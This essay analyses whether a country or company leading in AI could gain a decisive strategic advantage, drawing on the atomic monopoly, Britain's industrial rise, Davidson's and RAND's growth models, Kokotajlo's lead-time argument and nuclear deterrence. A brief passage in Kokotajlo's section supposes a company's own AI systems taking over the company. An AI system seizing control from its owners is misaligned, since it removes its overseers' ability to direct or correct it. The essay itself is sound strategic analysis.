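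Christiano also suggests that early atomic bombs cost about as much as TNT with the same explosive energy. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* compares a $25 million bomb with $21 million of TNT, but assumes a bomb of 200 kilotons (equal to 200,000 tons of TNT). Bombs in the 1940s were closer to 20 kilotons, the size that AI Impacts use in a longer account of the costs. The equivalent TNT would have cost about $2 million, so the atomic bomb was about twelve times more expensive, and its real advantage was that one aeroplane could deliver it.

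Christiano tentatively concludes that a four-year lead in nuclear weapons would have been a decisive strategic advantage, while a two-year lead probably would not. A commenter on his post objects that this hardly makes the bomb special, since either side in the Second World War would have won with four extra years of progress in aircraft, tanks or code-breaking. This objection does not refute the physical argument, but that argument depends on an unusual gap in nature, so anyone who expects AI to advance just as abruptly needs a reason to think AI has a similar gap.

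### Sole possession and usable superiority

The strongest evidence against a decisive American advantage is that the Soviet Union had recently survived the German invasion. By November 1941 German forces had occupied territory that had held about 40% of the Soviet population and produced 58% of the country's steel. About 27 million Soviet people died in the war, ten times the deaths that the Harmon committee expected from an atomic attack, and the Soviet government neither collapsed nor surrendered.

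A comparison with conventional bombing supports the same conclusion. The US Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that matching the damage from the Hiroshima bomb would have taken 220 B-29s carrying a total of about 2,100 tons of conventional bombs. At that rate, the 50 atomic bombs of 1948 were equivalent to about 105,000 tons, and the 170 of 1949 to about 357,000 tons. The Allies dropped around 1.4 million tons on Germany, whose arms production kept rising until 1944.

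Neither comparison is conclusive. An atomic attack would have done its damage within a month, while the bombing of Germany took years. In 1941 the Soviet Union moved more than 1,500 factories east, and it later received food, trucks and much of its aviation fuel from the United States. It would have had no such help in a war against the United States, and the Harmon committee expected it to lose most of its capacity to make aviation fuel. But the committee assumed in its estimates that no bomber would fail or be shot down. Several commenters on *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* doubt that slow, propeller-driven B-29s could have got past the new jet fighters.

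The size of the stockpile was also partly a choice. In July 1945 Groves expected production to reach seven bombs a month by December and to keep rising. At seven a month from the start of 1946, the United States would have built almost 300 bombs by the middle of 1949, although the trouble at Hanford might have prevented this. It could probably have been in a much stronger position if it had stayed on a war footing. This supports Bostrom's more cautious claim that the United States may have been able to achieve a decisive advantage, but not the claim that it already had one.

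A nuclear monopoly gives a state usable superiority only if it also has enough weapons, a way to deliver them, knowledge of the targets, and a government willing to use them. To turn that superiority into control, the United States would then have had to occupy or inspect the Soviet Union, and eventually other countries. A state facing a nuclear monopoly can also keep each dispute too small to justify an atomic war, as the Soviet Union did in Berlin. Avey's *Tempting Fate* examines this and other cases in which states without nuclear weapons confronted states that had them.

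A country's share of the world's nuclear weapons can fall while the damage it can do grows. If the Soviet Union had about five bombs in 1950, a common estimate, the American share had fallen to about 98%. But the United States had 299 bombs by then, three-quarters more than the year before, so it could do far more damage to the Soviet Union than during most of the monopoly.

Another commenter on Christiano's post thinks the bomb is a poor analogy for AI because the United States needed years to go from the first bomb to mass production, whereas anyone with a finished program can copy it at once. An AI developer could therefore turn sole possession into usable superiority much faster. The developer would still need enough computers to run the copies, and its projects in the physical world would face delays more like those of the 1940s.

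## Carrying Britain's rise over to a country or company that leads in AI

If AI raised the US share of world output as industrialization raised Britain's, the United States might end up producing nearly three-quarters of the total. Tom Davidson suggests a figure like this in Forethought's essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world. He calls the essay speculative and tentative, but he gives enough of the arithmetic for readers to check it. The result depends mostly on which years of British history are used for the comparison.

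### The calculation

Davidson puts Britain's share of world GDP at 1% in 1500 and 8% in 1900, an eightfold rise. The United States produces about 25% of world output today, a ratio of 1 to 3 with the rest of the world. Multiplying that ratio by eight gives 8 to 3, or a share of about 73% (8/11). Davidson writes 72% in a note and rounds it to 70% in the essay. He puts China's share at about 20%, a ratio of 1 to 4, and the same rise would take that ratio to 8 to 4, or a share of two-thirds.

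The same sum works for any country. If *s* is the country's current share, written as a fraction, and its output grows by a factor *m* times as large as everyone else's, then

new share = *ms* / (1 − *s* + *ms*)

Here *ms* is the country's new output and 1 − *s* is everyone else's, both divided by the rest of the world's growth factor. For the United States with *m* = 8, the new share is 2 / 2.75, or 73%.

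A country reaches half of world output when *ms* equals 1 − *s*, so the United States needs only *m* = 3. If other countries grew by 3% a year for ten years, American output would have to grow by about 15% a year to reach half in that time. Much larger shares are far harder to reach, since 90% requires *m* = 27 and 99% requires *m* = 297.

Most of the apparent margin in Davidson's conclusion comes from measuring Britain's rise from 1500. Measured from then, the rise is eightfold, well above the threefold rise that America needs.

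### Changing the start date

The table repeats the calculation for other periods, using British and world GDP from Maddison's *World GDP, 20 Countries and Regional Totals, 0–1998 A.D*. It gives the United States two starting points, 25% at market exchange rates and 15% at purchasing power parity. China starts at 20%, also at purchasing power parity.

| Period | Rise in Britain's leader-to-rest ratio | United States, from 25% | United States, from 15% | China, from 20% |
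|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1500–1870 | 8.7 | 74% | 61% | 68% |
| 1500–1913 | 7.9 | 72% | 58% | 66% |
| 1700–1870 | 3.4 | 53% | 37% | 46% |
| 1700–1913 | 3.1 | 50% | 35% | 43% |
| 1820–1870 | 1.8 | 38% | 24% | 31% |

Davidson multiplies America's ratio by the rise in Britain's share instead of the rise in Britain's ratio. Doing this for the three periods that end in 1870 lowers the results in the 25% column by one or two percentage points, to 73%, 51% and 37%.

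Of Maddison's dates, 1700 is probably the best starting point for estimating what industrial technology did for Britain. Starting in 1500 would also count more than two centuries of earlier growth in farming, trade and population, and by 1820 British mills had been spinning cotton by machine for about fifty years. Applying Britain's rise since 1700 to the United States gives it almost exactly half of world output, though small errors in Maddison's rough early data could move that share above or below half.

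Maddison measured Britain's rise at purchasing power parity, so America's 15% share on that measure is the more consistent starting point. From there, the United States passes half only if Britain's rise is counted from 1500. Davidson's starting shares mix two measures, since America's 25% is at market rates, while China's share of about 20% is at purchasing power parity and would be only about 17% at market rates. If both countries start from their shares at purchasing power parity, the same rise puts China ahead of the United States in every row.

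About half of Britain's rise came from population growth. Counting only the rise in income per head relative to the world average, the multiple is about 2.9 from 1500, which would take the United States from 25% to 49%, or about 1.8 from 1700, which would take it to 38%. But population growth may belong in the comparison, because a country with AI that can do human work could in effect add workers by building more computers and robots, perhaps much faster than Britain added people.

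Britain is also only one of several countries whose share rose quickly. In Maddison's table, America's leader-to-rest ratio rose thirteenfold between 1820 and 1913, and a similar rise today would take the United States' share from 25% to 81%. But America's nineteenth-century growth depended on millions of immigrants and a great deal of new farmland. Japan's ratio rose 2.7-fold between 1950 and 1973, and China's rose by the same factor between 1973 and 1998. A 2.7-fold rise today would take the United States' share to 47%, but Japan and China were catching up with richer countries and could copy existing technology. None of these cases isolates what a country gains by leading in a new technology.

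### Why half of world output matters

Davidson is interested in half because a country that reached it might then pull further ahead. Growth in recent decades has been roughly exponential, so countries growing at the same rate keep the same relative sizes. Davidson expects AGI that can also do physical work to make growth superexponential. Today a richer country cannot quickly turn its extra output into more workers. With AGI it could build more computers and robots, whose output would pay for still more. He acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

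He illustrates this with the equation

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is a country's output at the start, *Y*(*t*) is its output *t* years later, and *k* is a constant. The equation makes an economy's growth rate equal to *k* times its output, so an economy that is twice as big grows twice as fast.

Suppose the world consists of two blocs that don't trade with each other, with outputs of 60 and 40, and *k* is 0.001. The larger bloc initially grows 6% a year and the smaller one 4%. After ten years their outputs are 150 and 67, and the larger bloc's share has risen from 60% to 69%. After fifteen years their outputs are 600 and 100, and the larger bloc's share is 86%. A bloc that started with 40% would lose share at the same pace, which is why Davidson treats half as the threshold.

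He makes the same point with lead times. If the leader's output is 50% larger than the follower's and both grow at 3% a year, the leader is about 14 years ahead. Suppose both then follow the same path of accelerating growth, with the follower always 14 years behind. Once output doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, so the leader's output is 2⁷ = 128 times the follower's and over 99% of their combined output, though its lead is still 14 years.

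The threshold is half only if *k* is the same for everyone, as when all countries get the same AI at the same time. If the leader's technology gives it a *k* twice as high, it grows faster than the rest of the world from any share above a third. If its *k* is three times as high, the threshold is a quarter, a share the United States already has at market exchange rates. A leader with better AI might therefore not need a rise like Britain's. But as others copy its technology, their *k* rises towards the leader's and the threshold moves back towards half.

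The equation also gives infinite output after a finite time (about 17 years for the larger bloc), so it can describe only a limited period. Davidson expects technology to reach its limits eventually, after which the followers would catch up. The leader could prevent this by claiming the solar energy in space before they do, which is more than a billion times what reaches the Earth. Davidson is unsure whether a country with 60% of world output could take more than 60% of that energy, particularly if other countries anticipated this. A country that had already reached 90% could make its lead permanent by taking only a proportional share.

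### Davidson's objections to his own argument

Davidson thinks the relevant unit is the trading bloc, because countries trade with one another. The United States, with 25% of world output, could not outgrow a bloc containing every other country. He also doubts that it could gain a majority share through bargaining, because a country that would shrink towards irrelevance without trade has little leverage. Trade has not brought the United States to half of world output over the past century.

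A country that already has more than half of world output is in a much better bargaining position, because it could stop trading and still outgrow the others. It could therefore insist on terms that preserve its lead. Davidson thinks the United States and its allies could form a bloc of this size now. His figures for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to about 50.5%, so losing any one member would bring the bloc below half unless another country, such as South Korea, joined.

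No country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, require machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply, and an American company would need years to reproduce them. Davidson imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts every country's output to a third, so a country with 60% of world output still has 60%. That result depends on everyone losing equally. If the leader's output fell to a third and everyone else's only to half, its share would drop to 50%. The leader might lose more than the others because it needs foreign machines, or less because they need its AI.

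Davidson thinks that a gradual separation is more likely and that even a large loss would be brief. Recovering from a threefold fall in output takes about 1.6 doublings, which is 19 months if output doubles every year and seven weeks if it doubles every month. A government might accept such a loss in exchange for lasting dominance, but only if it was confident that growth would become that fast.

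Davidson finds the objection about technological diffusion harder to answer. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before responding, it published a graph showing that the model did better when it used more compute to respond. He thinks even this graph made similar systems easier to build. Foreign developers can also train models on the outputs of any model they can pay to use, and take apart any chip or robot they can buy.

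Companies in the leading country would have strong reasons to sell abroad. A sale makes both the buyer and the seller richer, but people in the buyer's country also learn about the technology, so the leader's income rises while its share of world income falls. A government that wanted its country to outgrow the rest of the world would have to ban many profitable sales. Britain's Parliament faced a similar conflict over exports of textile machines.

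Most of the world's factories and manual workers are also outside the United States. For instance, Davidson expects American AI systems to instruct German workers on how to build advanced robots in German factories. Those robots would build more robots there. An American company with a monopoly might keep most of the profit, but competition between American companies could leave much of it with the German firms.

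*Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives another reason to doubt that a large lead would last. Current security cannot stop a capable state from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. A rival could therefore catch up by theft if it had the skill to use and improve the stolen model and enough chips to run it, which makes theft by China a more serious problem than theft by a small country. An AI system that would give its owner a decisive advantage over a rival using today's AI also might not give one over a rival whose system was only slightly worse.

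Copying might still be too slow to matter if the followers have no AI comparable to the leader's. If the leader's technology advanced at a hundred times the normal pace, foreign engineers who needed a year to copy a product would end up a century behind by normal standards. With AI nearly as good as the leader's, they might copy products almost as fast as the leader could invent them, since they would have a finished product to study. How much diffusion slows the leader therefore depends largely on how good the followers' AI is at the time.

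Davidson concludes that a country or bloc with more than half of world output could probably outgrow the others, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop diffusion. He can imagine this happening if a small group seized power in the leading country and used obedient AI systems to run it. He thinks it more likely that the United States and its allies would extend their export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

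Davidson also asks whether the winners would fear setting a precedent. If 51 of 100 equal partners could leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first split. He thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and a national government could forbid part of its economy from breaking away. A bloc of sovereign states has no such government, so the United States and its allies would depend largely on a shared ideology to stay together.

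Throughout, he leaves out military questions, such as whether nuclear weapons would allow a much poorer country to resist.

### Could a company outgrow the world?

Davidson thinks a company is less likely than a country to outgrow the rest of the world, but still finds it "strikingly plausible" that one could. The company would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI. It might get one by being the first to automate AI research and then buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable regulation or sabotaging its competitors. The monopoly would give it nearly all of the world's cognitive labour, but it would still have few factories and machines.

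It would then have to build up physical capital before a competitor caught up. Davidson estimates the world's stock at $400 trillion, by multiplying world output of about $100 trillion by four. At $1 trillion a year, buying half of that would take 200 years. But suppose the company had $1 trillion of capital that could build copies of itself, such as robots and the factories that make them. If that capital doubled every month, the company would have $512 trillion after nine months, more than everyone else combined.

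The table varies the doubling time and assumes, as he does, that the rest of the world's capital stays at $400 trillion.

| Doubling time | Capital after nine months | Time to reach $400 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $512 trillion | 9 months |
| 2 months | $23 trillion | 17 months |
| 3 months | $8 trillion | 26 months |
| 6 months | $2.8 trillion | 4.3 years |
| 1 year | $1.7 trillion | 8.6 years |

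Davidson estimates that immediately after AGI, physical capital would take about a year to double. At that speed, the company would need to keep its monopoly for more than eight years. He later decided to count from the point when AI has finished rapidly improving its own software, because the company would by then have much better AI to design its robots. That makes shorter doubling times more plausible, but he still thinks the company would probably fail.

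The target of half the world's capital may be too strict, since a company with almost all of the cognitive labour might produce half of the world's output with a smaller share of the capital. But the model leaves out anyone who might interfere. The company would need land, materials and electricity, and suppliers such as ASML could demand a large part of the profits or wait for a competitor to make a better offer. Governments could tax its factories. The company's own government would also have good reason to step in, because industrial capacity on this scale could quickly produce weapons. The US government broke up Standard Oil even though it was only a small part of the American economy.

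An older estimate, from discussions of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, was that a team with a budget of $1 billion would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. This seems too low if the aim is a majority of world output. If the team starts out producing $1 billion a year and everyone else produces $100 trillion, a 10,000-fold gain brings the team to $10 trillion, about 9% of the new total. It would need a 100,000-fold gain to match everyone else. But $10 trillion a year is several times world military spending, so a 10,000-fold gain might be enough for a team that wanted military power and could buy it freely.

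The productivity gain a team needs is inversely proportional to its budget. A project with $100 billion a year would need to become 1,000 times as productive to match the rest of the world.

### A second Great Divergence?

The US president's Council of Economic Advisers asks in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) whether AI will make countries' economies diverge as the Industrial Revolution did. Historians call that earlier split the Great Divergence. The Council excludes AGI and considers AI that replaces some but not all human work.

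The studies it collects give widely different estimates of how much such AI would raise GDP. Daron Acemoglu estimates 0.9–1.6% over ten years for the United States, while Aldasoro and colleagues estimate 20–45%. The Council suggests that the lowest estimates already look wrong, because AI investment added 1.3% to American GDP, at an annual rate, in the first half of 2025. This argument is weak because spending on data centres counts towards GDP immediately, whether or not the AI they run ever makes other industries more productive.

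Even under the highest of these estimates, the United States would not come close to producing half of world output. If American GDP rose by 45% and no other country gained anything, *m* would be 1.45 and the American share would go from 25% to 33%. A rise that large would be less than Britain's between 1820 and 1870.

The Council also cites Hanson's 2001 estimate that the economy would grow by at least 45% a year if AI could do every human task. If the United States alone grew at that rate while other countries grew at 3%, it would account for half of world output after just over three years. The forecast therefore depends far more on whether AI can replace all human labour than on any detail of British history.

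The Council finds that the United States leads on most measures of AI investment, performance and adoption, although it wrote for an administration that seeks "American AI dominance". Its data also give some support to the diffusion objection, since the United States accounted for only 19% of visits to ChatGPT and the best models from different countries were close in quality.

### The RAND simulations

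Tobias Sytsma of RAND, an American research organisation, assumes in *Decisive Economic Advantage* that AGI can fully replace human labour. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a state of competition in which a lead reinforces itself, so that the follower becomes steadily less able to catch up. His definition depends on whether the gap is growing or shrinking, so it has no threshold like Davidson's half of world output.

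His model follows a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in AI technology, in how widely they use it, and in hardware. Some versions add a gap in other capital. Three kinds of feedback can widen these gaps:

- Better AI speeds up AI research.
- Wider use produces data and experience that improve the AI.
- Income from AI pays for more computing hardware, which allows still more use.

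Diffusion and delays in building new capital counteract this feedback. As a simplified example, if feedback widened a gap by 30% a year and copying narrowed it by 10%, the gap would keep growing even if it started very small. With the two numbers reversed, even a large lead would disappear.

In 40–60% of Sytsma's 4,000 runs, the leader reached a hundredfold income gap, which would give it 99% of total income in a world of two blocs. No historical precedent comes near this. By Maddison's figures, British GDP in 1870 was only about 1.4 times that of France or Germany, and American GDP in 1950 was 2.9 times that of the Soviet Union.

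Of the runs that reached the hundredfold gap, 96% involved AI speeding up its own development. Their median time was about ten years, and the fastest took three. The 82 runs that reached the gap through accumulation alone took about 14.5 years.

Sytsma lists several assumptions besides full replacement of labour, and some of them probably make lasting dominance more common in the results:

- **One good.** The economy produces a single good with uniform technology. No country in the model can depend on another for something like ASML's machines, so the simulations can't test Davidson's objection about self-sufficiency.
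- **Constant feedback.** The strength of each feedback stays the same throughout a run. If AI research became harder as it advanced, some gaps that grow without limit in the model would stop growing or close.
- **Fixed savings rates.** A country that is falling behind does not respond by saving and investing more.
- **Simple hardware and markets.** Hardware is a single quantity, and competitive markets put resources to their best use.
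- **Safe and reliable AI.** Nobody misuses AGI or loses control of it, and it works wherever people deploy it.

An appendix considers what happens when AGI replaces human labour only imperfectly. The model measures income, not military power, and leaves out third countries.

Sytsma tested policies the follower could use against a growing gap. One was to slow the leader's AI research and restrict its ability to expand, as export controls on chips might. His shorter essay on the results, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, reports what happened when the follower waited until the leader's income was five times its own. The policy then prevented a hundredfold gap in over 90% of the cases driven by accumulation, but in only 12% of those driven by AI improving itself. Acting early with weak measures worked better than acting late with strong ones. The United States and Germany overtook Britain without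 having to slow it down.

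## Measuring a lead in years instead of shares

Davidson's arithmetic starts from the leader's size, but in his 2019 essay Kokotajlo considered how far ahead the leader is. He argued that a single AI project might gain a decisive strategic advantage from a lead of a few years, or even a few months, without ever producing more innovations than everyone else combined. He put the chance of this at 30% or more, even if takeoff was gradual. A few months later he decided that a main step in the argument was wrong.

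### From thirty years to three

Kokotajlo was answering people who expected many AI projects to advance together, as countries did in the Industrial Revolution. They often cited Christiano, whom Kokotajlo had heard say that the future would be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". For a rough comparison, Maddison's figures imply that world output would have taken about 75 years to double at its 1820–1870 growth rate and 33 years at its 1870–1913 rate. Doubling in four years, as in Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, is 8 to 19 times faster, and doubling in one year is 33 to 75 times faster.

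Kokotajlo accepted the comparison but drew a different conclusion from it. He used chess's Elo ratings, in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90% of the time. He claimed that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country would have had an advantage of at least 400 points over the entire world of 30 years earlier. For example, he thought the Germany of 1939 would probably have beaten the whole world of 1910.

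If a 30-year lead was enough in the industrial era, a 3-year lead should be enough if progress becomes 10 times faster, and a lead of 0.3 years, or about four months, should be enough if it becomes 100 times faster.

The result depends on the 30-year figure as much as on the speed-up. In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, Christiano guessed that a four-year lead was enough for nuclear weapons. Speed-ups of 10 and 100 times would shorten four years to about five months and two weeks, respectively.

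### Warships, aircraft and colonial wars

Kokotajlo says the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and a single ship of a new type could often defeat a whole fleet of the old type. A battle in the American Civil War partly supports him. On 8 March 1862 the Confederate ironclad *Virginia* destroyed two large wooden warships, whose shot mostly bounced off its armour. The next morning it met the *Monitor*, a Union ironclad, and the two fought to a draw. Britain's *Dreadnought* outclassed every earlier battleship in 1906, but Germany launched its first equivalent in 1908. A much better design gave its owner only a short lead, because any navy with good shipyards could build similar ships.

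Kokotajlo's example of aircraft is convincing for air combat. A 1945 fighter could have shot down planes from 1915 until it ran out of ammunition. But it would also have needed fuel, spare parts and airfields. One critic made this objection about Germany, arguing that 1910 industry could not have supplied a 1939 army with enough fuel and steel, so its tanks would soon have stopped. Kokotajlo replied that Germany could have conquered Western Europe first, or reorganised its economy within a year or two.

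The colonial wars show how badly an army can lose to better weapons, but they don't measure a 30-year lead. Many of the defeated societies had no modern industry, and European powers often had local allies. The advantage could also disappear where the weapons spread, as it did in 1896, when an Ethiopian army with many imported European rifles defeated an Italian army at Adwa.

Kokotajlo's evidence therefore supports a claim about winning battles better than a claim about taking over the world. No industrial power was ever 30 years ahead of all its rivals at once, so the second claim has never been tested directly. He acknowledged this, and thought any of the great powers of 1910 could have taken all of Africa, Asia and South America if the others had not stood in its way.

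### Would leaks speed up too?

Kokotajlo described a simple model to explain how one project could get so far ahead. Each project discovers ideas and either publishes them or keeps them secret. It can use its own secrets and all published ideas. The project with the most secrets therefore has the most ideas to work with, even if the other projects combined discover more.

Leaks and spies would reduce the lead, but Kokotajlo expected them to become only slightly more common while research became 10 to 100 times faster. People would still work in ordinary companies and use much the same internet. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. This example is weak support, because the Soviets spent much of that time finding uranium and building reactors. If AI also sped up this kind of work, the delay would shrink too.

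A shorter takeoff does leave less time for a theft. Suppose spies steal everything important from the leader at random times, once every three years on average. The leader then has a 37% chance of getting through three years without a theft, but a 90% chance of getting through 0.3 years. A follower also has to learn to use what it steals. One reader thought a few months might be too short for that, while another expected automated testing to speed up the learning too.

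Kokotajlo gave little weight to Britain's failed export bans because he thought a whole economy leaks far more information than one AI project. For the same reason, he doubted that a coalition could stop the leader. A broad coalition would struggle to keep its discoveries from a single company, and a small, secretive coalition would be just another project.

Christiano objected that secrecy costs money, because a company that sells its technology can spend the income on more research. Kokotajlo had noted that AI companies can survive for years on investors' money, but in an economy growing this fast, those investors would soon be poor compared with the owners of companies that sold. Kokotajlo mostly accepted the point. The computer engineer Wei Dai suggested getting around the problem by selling services without revealing how they work, as Google does with search. Kokotajlo suggested that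 a government could instead tax the booming economy to pay for a secret project, so that the project's budget grows as fast as the economy.

### Two cars on a ramp

Kokotajlo changed his mind because he realised that he had confused a lead in secret ideas with a lead in time, not because of any of these objections. If everyone discovers ideas ten times faster, a project needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay the same number of years ahead.

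He illustrated this with two identical cars that enter a motorway ramp three seconds apart. Suppose each accelerates by 3 metres per second every second for ten seconds, then stays at 30 metres per second. When the second car starts, the first is 13.5 metres ahead. Once both are at full speed, the gap is 90 metres, but the second car still passes every point three seconds after the first. Similarly, if all projects keep all their ideas secret, the leader's lead in ideas grows as progress speeds up, while its lead in time stays the same.

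In reality the leader learns most of what it knows from others. Kokotajlo supposed that 90% of its new ideas were public, and compared the public ideas to a strong wind pushing both cars. The wind speeds up both cars at the same moment, instead of speeding up the second three seconds after the first. The distance between them still grows a little, but the second car takes much less time to cover it.

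Suppose the public produces 90 ideas a year, the leader finds another 10 and keeps them secret, and a follower finds none of its own. A leader with 270 secret ideas is three years ahead, because the follower gains 90 a year. If everything becomes ten times faster, the follower gains 900 ideas a year, and the same 270 secrets give a lead of only 0.3 years. To be three years ahead again, the leader needs 2,700 secrets. It now finds 100 a year, so finding the other 2,430 would take about 24 years.

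Kokotajlo's calculation required a three-year lead at this speed, because that corresponds to a 30-year lead in the industrial era. A leader that starts three years ahead has a tenth of the required lead both before the speed-up and just after it. He concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a gradual takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

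### What Kokotajlo still believed

He still thought that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough if a project could keep it, and that leads of this length were fairly common in technology. He also guessed that doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give one company a decisive strategic advantage.

He did not derive the 30%. The table extends the example above to larger shares of research, again starting from a three-year lead before the speed-up. It shows how long the leader would need to build a lead worth 30 industrial years.

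| Leader's part of all new ideas | Progress 10 times faster | Progress 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 years | 2.4 years |
| 30% | 6.3 years | 8 months |
| 50% | 2.7 years | 3 months |

On these numbers, 30% would be enough in a takeoff lasting a few years only if progress were much more than ten times faster. The example leaves out leaks, which would make the leader's task harder. It also leaves out the chance that secret ideas might help the leader find more ideas, which would make the task easier. Kokotajlo considered this effect important. His guess is plausible if the effect is strong, but neither his historical cases nor the car model shows that it would be.

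Christiano agreed that a major power might get far enough ahead in technology to win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress sped up. He doubted that a company could do the same. If success depended mainly on computing power, a company would need a large part of the world's spending to have more of it than everyone else combined, and an effort that big would be more like a coalition of states than a project.

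Kokotajlo replied that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagined a company taking over the US government through AI-enhanced lobbying and activism rather than war, possibly after the company's own AI systems had taken over the company. A lead in time might then be enough for a company, but it would have to be a lead in political skill, and we can learn little about that from warships and aircraft.

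Another critic objected that the 30-year figure came from countries that were already a large part of the world. A project that spends $1 billion a year would have to double about 17 times to match the world economy. Kokotajlo agreed that smaller actors probably need longer leads, though he thought income was a poor measure of how close an actor is to taking over.

### Is six months enough?

In his original scenario, the leading project starts a year ahead and its lead narrows to six months. He equated six months with 15 to 150 years in the industrial era, but if progress were 10 to 100 times as fast as it was then, six months would equal 5 to 50 years. A six-month lead would reach his 30-year threshold only if progress were at least 60 times as fast.

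He returned to the question after Davidson published his essay on outgrowing the world, this time assuming progress would be 100 times faster. A six-month lead would then equal 50 years of progress in military technology, and he thought this would let even Israel outgrow everyone else, if nobody attacked or blockaded it. In *AI 2027*, a scenario he co-wrote, a project six months behind at this stage would not yet have AI that matched the best human researchers.

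Davidson agreed that the gap could be enormous. He estimated it might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times faster. But he expected rapid improvement in software to eventually run out, after which followers would soon have AI about as good as the leader's. If robots and factories still had years of growth ahead, the followers could catch up. Kokotajlo thought the growth in software and in industry would overlap, so the leader would already have more than half of the useful output by then.

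Davidson considered a company with a six-month lead and about $250 billion of physical capital that could double in a month. After six months it would have $16 trillion, or 4% of the world's $400 trillion. To match the rest of the world within those six months, its capital would have to double every 17 days on average. He thought doubling times might keep falling, but that the company would probably still fall short.

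The leader might also use its six months to extend its lead. Kokotajlo expected a project with superintelligent AI to look for ways to slow its rivals, by political manoeuvring or sabotage. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes a small lead that grows rapidly once AI automates AI research, until the leader can interfere with its adversaries' projects. Davidson thought Kokotajlo's strongest argument was that a leader could keep a monopoly through sabotage. This plan is also risky, because rivals who notice it have good reason to act before the gap widens further.

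Military organisations may be too slow to use a lead of months. According to *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, testing a breakthrough and fitting it into military doctrine takes far longer than making it, especially when a mistake could mean nuclear retaliation. Winter-Levy, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, and Lalwani, a former White House official, said in the interview that nuclear deterrence restrains even states with far better technology.

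*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, however, argues that rivals might not have time to respond. Technology has so far advanced slowly enough for nuclear states to protect their second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Automated military research could put the United States years, decades or even centuries ahead before other states could react. Both arguments could be right, in which case a six-month lead would produce weapons that were decisive on paper but that no government yet dared to rely on.

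### When a share and a lead time disagree

Suppose the leader's output starts doubling before anyone else's, the others' output stays constant during this head start, and afterwards everyone's output grows at the same rate. Each doubling during the head start doubles the ratio of the leader's output to everyone else's combined. The table shows how quickly the leader's output must double to reach half of the total.

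| Leader's share at the start | Doublings needed | With a six-month lead | With a three-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.6 | every 3.8 months | every 1.9 years |
| 15% | 2.5 | every 2.4 months | every 1.2 years |
| 5% | 4.2 | every 6 weeks | every 8.5 months |
| 0.25% | 8.6 | every 3 weeks | every 4 months |

If output doubles once a year, a six-month lead raises a country's share from 25% to only 32%, so its starting share is a better guide than its lead. If output doubles every two weeks, the same lead gives a majority even to an actor that starts with 0.25%, so its small starting share would be misleading. A large economy's share can instead overstate its position. In Bairoch's figures for 1860, China has almost the same share of world manufacturing as Britain, although Chinese industry was decades behind.

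The two measures are also connected, because a follower with more resources catches up sooner. In his example, Kokotajlo first gave Israel 5% of the world's compute and the United States more than ten times as much. He then withdrew this version because he thought the Americans, with so much more compute, would quickly close a six-month gap.

Economic statistics may also show a lead too late. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo agrees that the GDP of the most advanced countries is a better guide than world GDP, since growth would presumably speed up there first. But a project that kept its best AI for its own research might not appear in either figure until it began to sell or build something. An estimate of its lead in years would be more useful than its share of output, though outsiders would find the lead much harder to measure.

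## When a large share did not give control and a small one did

The United States produces about 1,000 times as much as North Korea and still can't make it give up its nuclear weapons. In 1532, a Spanish force of 168 men captured the ruler of the largest empire in the Americas, and about a year later the Spanish held its capital. So even an accurate forecast of an AI leader's share or lead time isn't enough to predict what the leader could make others do.

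### Wealth against nuclear weapons

After Davidson published his essay on outgrowing the world, Winter-Levy wrote to him to object that the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, but the United States can't dominate either country. Before nuclear weapons, a state needed a large population and a strong economy to defend itself, because it had to match its enemy's forces. A state with second-strike capability only has to threaten more damage than its enemy will accept. Winter-Levy concluded that even explosive growth would give the leader little power over nuclear-armed states as long as deterrence held.

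Russia is a weaker example than it looks, because the factor of 15 uses market exchange rates. At purchasing power parity, the American economy is less than five times as large as Russia's. North Korea is a better example, since its economy is tiny next to that of the United States on any measure of output.

Nuclear deterrence limits coercion but doesn't end it. Winter-Levy and Lalwani explain in their interview with 80,000 Hours that when both sides have nuclear weapons, the outcome of a dispute depends less on their relative strength than on which side cares more and will risk more. The richer state may still get its way on lesser matters, but it can't safely threaten the other's territory or government. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a proposal by an AI safety researcher and two technology executives, makes a similar distinction. A state with "subnuclear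 dominance" could subdue its rivals in many ways without disturbing nuclear deterrence, while a state with a "strategic monopoly" could override deterrence and control them completely. Only a strategic monopoly would be a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense.

A large share can fail to give control even when the opponent has no nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy points out that the United States lost wars to such opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan despite having far better technology.

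### Could growth remove the deterrent?

Davidson agreed that he had overlooked this problem. He replied that a country with such a large economic advantage would also gain a large technological one, and could probably eventually remove its rivals' second-strike capability. He called this speculative. One of his readers suggested that a country with most of its industry and many of its people in space would have little to fear from missiles. But the country would still have to protect everyone who stayed on Earth.

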